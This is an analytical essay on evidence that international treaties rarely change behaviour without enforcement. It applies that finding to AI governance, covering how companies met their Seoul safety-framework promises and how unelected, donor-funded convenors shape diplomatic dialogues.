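A treaty achieves little if governments sign it and then behave as before. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of the evidence on treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and pooled the 82 of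 higher quality.

These studies measured outcomes ranging from pollution to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a treaty appears to cut pollution by 10 per cent with a standard error of 5, Z is 2. If another appears to cut child labour by 30 per cent with a standard error of 30, Z is only 1, although the estimated effect is larger. The pooled results are therefore better evidence of whether treaties had a detectable effect than of how large it was.

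The table gives the main results, which Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise for policymakers:

| | Measurable intended effect | Little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Trade and finance | Environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security |
| Design, outside trade and finance | Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion | Complaint procedures, oversight, transparency |
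| Forum | Economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization | UN agencies, human rights organisations |
| Stage | Signing | Ratification, entry into force |

In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answered the title question, "Not really." Some treaties even seemed to do harm. Countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it. The earlier world trade agreement, by contrast, was associated with less child labour.

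A treaty may have had an effect that studies failed to detect. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough. Comparing members with non-members can also miss part of what a treaty does. Suppose a weapons ban leads members to cut their use by 60 per cent, and the resulting stigma leads non-members to cut theirs by 40 per cent. In the comparison, the ban's effect would appear to be only 20 percentage points. If supporters of the landmine treaty are right that it restrained the United States, a non-member, that restraint would make the treaty look less effective in this kind of study.

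The finding on enforcement matters most for AI. Governments and companies have mainly promised forms of transparency: publishing test results, reporting incidents and explaining their safety policies. The review gives little reason to expect such promises to change behaviour on their own. Verification also needs to be backed by penalties. Poirier and Hoffman think that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

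Correlations don't support so strong a conclusion. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to an AI treaty would drive away the countries it most needs to bind. The United States objected to the Paris statement even though it had no penalties, which suggests that this is a real danger.

The review also offers some support for starting with a small group. Agreements seemed to have weaker effects when more countries negotiated them, possibly because the negotiators diluted the text to accommodate everyone. Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive.

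Treaties had their largest effects when governments signed them, much smaller ones at ratification and none when the treaty came into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work by changing what officials regard as normal. Convenors could plausibly help bring about that change by getting officials to talk to experts and to one another. But a government may sign a treaty because it has just decided to change its policy, in which case the effect would appear around the date of signing even if the negotiations had persuaded nobody. The pattern also raises doubts about how long agreements last, and the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that governments may abandon even an established legal duty when they face a new military threat.

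### How companies kept their Seoul promises

K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme, says non-binding agreements attract more participants partly because they carry "no built-in cost for non-compliance." The promises 16 companies made at Seoul are a good test of what such agreements achieve, because the companies' safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

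By then, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited by ITU. The Midas Project (2025), the American watchdog that produced the tracker, named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that had not fully met the commitments.

The Midas Project also graded the quality of the companies' frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project thought every company's risk thresholds were vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, which was foreseeable because each company chose its own thresholds. The group campaigns for stricter safety practices, and a more lenient grader might have given higher marks, but anyone can easily check whether a company has published a framework.

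METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a later count, made after four more companies had signed. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published policies, though the company list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* marks xAI's as a draft. This count isn't directly comparable with the tracker's six out of 16, because METR counted companies that had published a policy, while the tracker counted only those that had fulfilled every part of their promise.

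Neither count shows how much the Seoul summit caused. METR dates the first such policies to September 2023, eight months before the summit, so some companies were promising to do what they already did. The deadline may have led others to adopt policies sooner. Researchers would usually test this by comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but so many leading developers signed that few good comparisons remain.

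### Unelected convenors and interested funders

Convenors are unelected, but they decide who may speak and what is discussed. Research suggests that this problem is hard to avoid. Organisers of Israeli-Palestinian dialogues chose people close to power because they could carry ideas to officials. In Yemen and Syria, women were rarely that close to power. Groups chosen for their influence tend to leave out the people who have the least, and the AI for Good commission, whose members included presidents and chief executives, followed the same pattern.

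Donors can also influence a dialogue through what they choose to fund, without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Çuhadar and Dayton found that some organisers blamed the Israeli-Palestinian conflict on the occupation or unequal power but ran projects about prejudice and stereotypes. The researchers attribute this partly to money being easier to obtain for some kinds of work than for others. An AI company that paid for meetings about terrorists misusing models, but never for meetings about limits on training, would affect what diplomats had ready to discuss.

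Investors' interests are harder to judge. Jaan Tallinn, whose Future of Life Institute sponsors AI Safety Connect, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics could say that strict rules would protect an established company from new competitors, but the slowdown Tallinn wants would presumably cost the leading laboratories' investors money.

The simplest response is for convenors to disclose their funders, so that governments can judge their proposals with those funders in mind. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has named its funders, but the published accounts of the INHR and Shaikh Group meetings name none. Disclosing participants is harder because some would stop speaking freely or be at risk.

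Mixed funding gives a convenor more independence. A donor that provides 60 per cent of the budget can end the dialogue by leaving, whereas a convenor with five equal donors can continue if one leaves. This works only if the donors want different things. Five AI companies, or five foundations that all want a ban on superintelligence, would not be a usefully mixed group.

Published summaries let people who were not invited challenge the result. Guest and colleagues, who recommend such summaries, also want participants to have a real say in the conclusions, even when the organiser arrives with proposals. Otherwise a dialogue may just add famous names to the organiser's opinion. A summary would be more useful if it recorded disagreements, which an organiser hoping to announce a consensus may prefer to omit.

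The strongest defence of convenors is that only governments can adopt convenors' proposals. Kennedy criticised the Pugwash scientists' black boxes, and American officials ignored most of what campaigners asked for at Oslo. But if ten inspection schemes are possible and a convenor works out only three, officials may never consider the other seven. The United States can pay its own experts to look for them, while a small state may have to rely on the convenor's list.

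Elected legislatures provide a further check on treaties, but they usually have no vote on a non-binding declaration.
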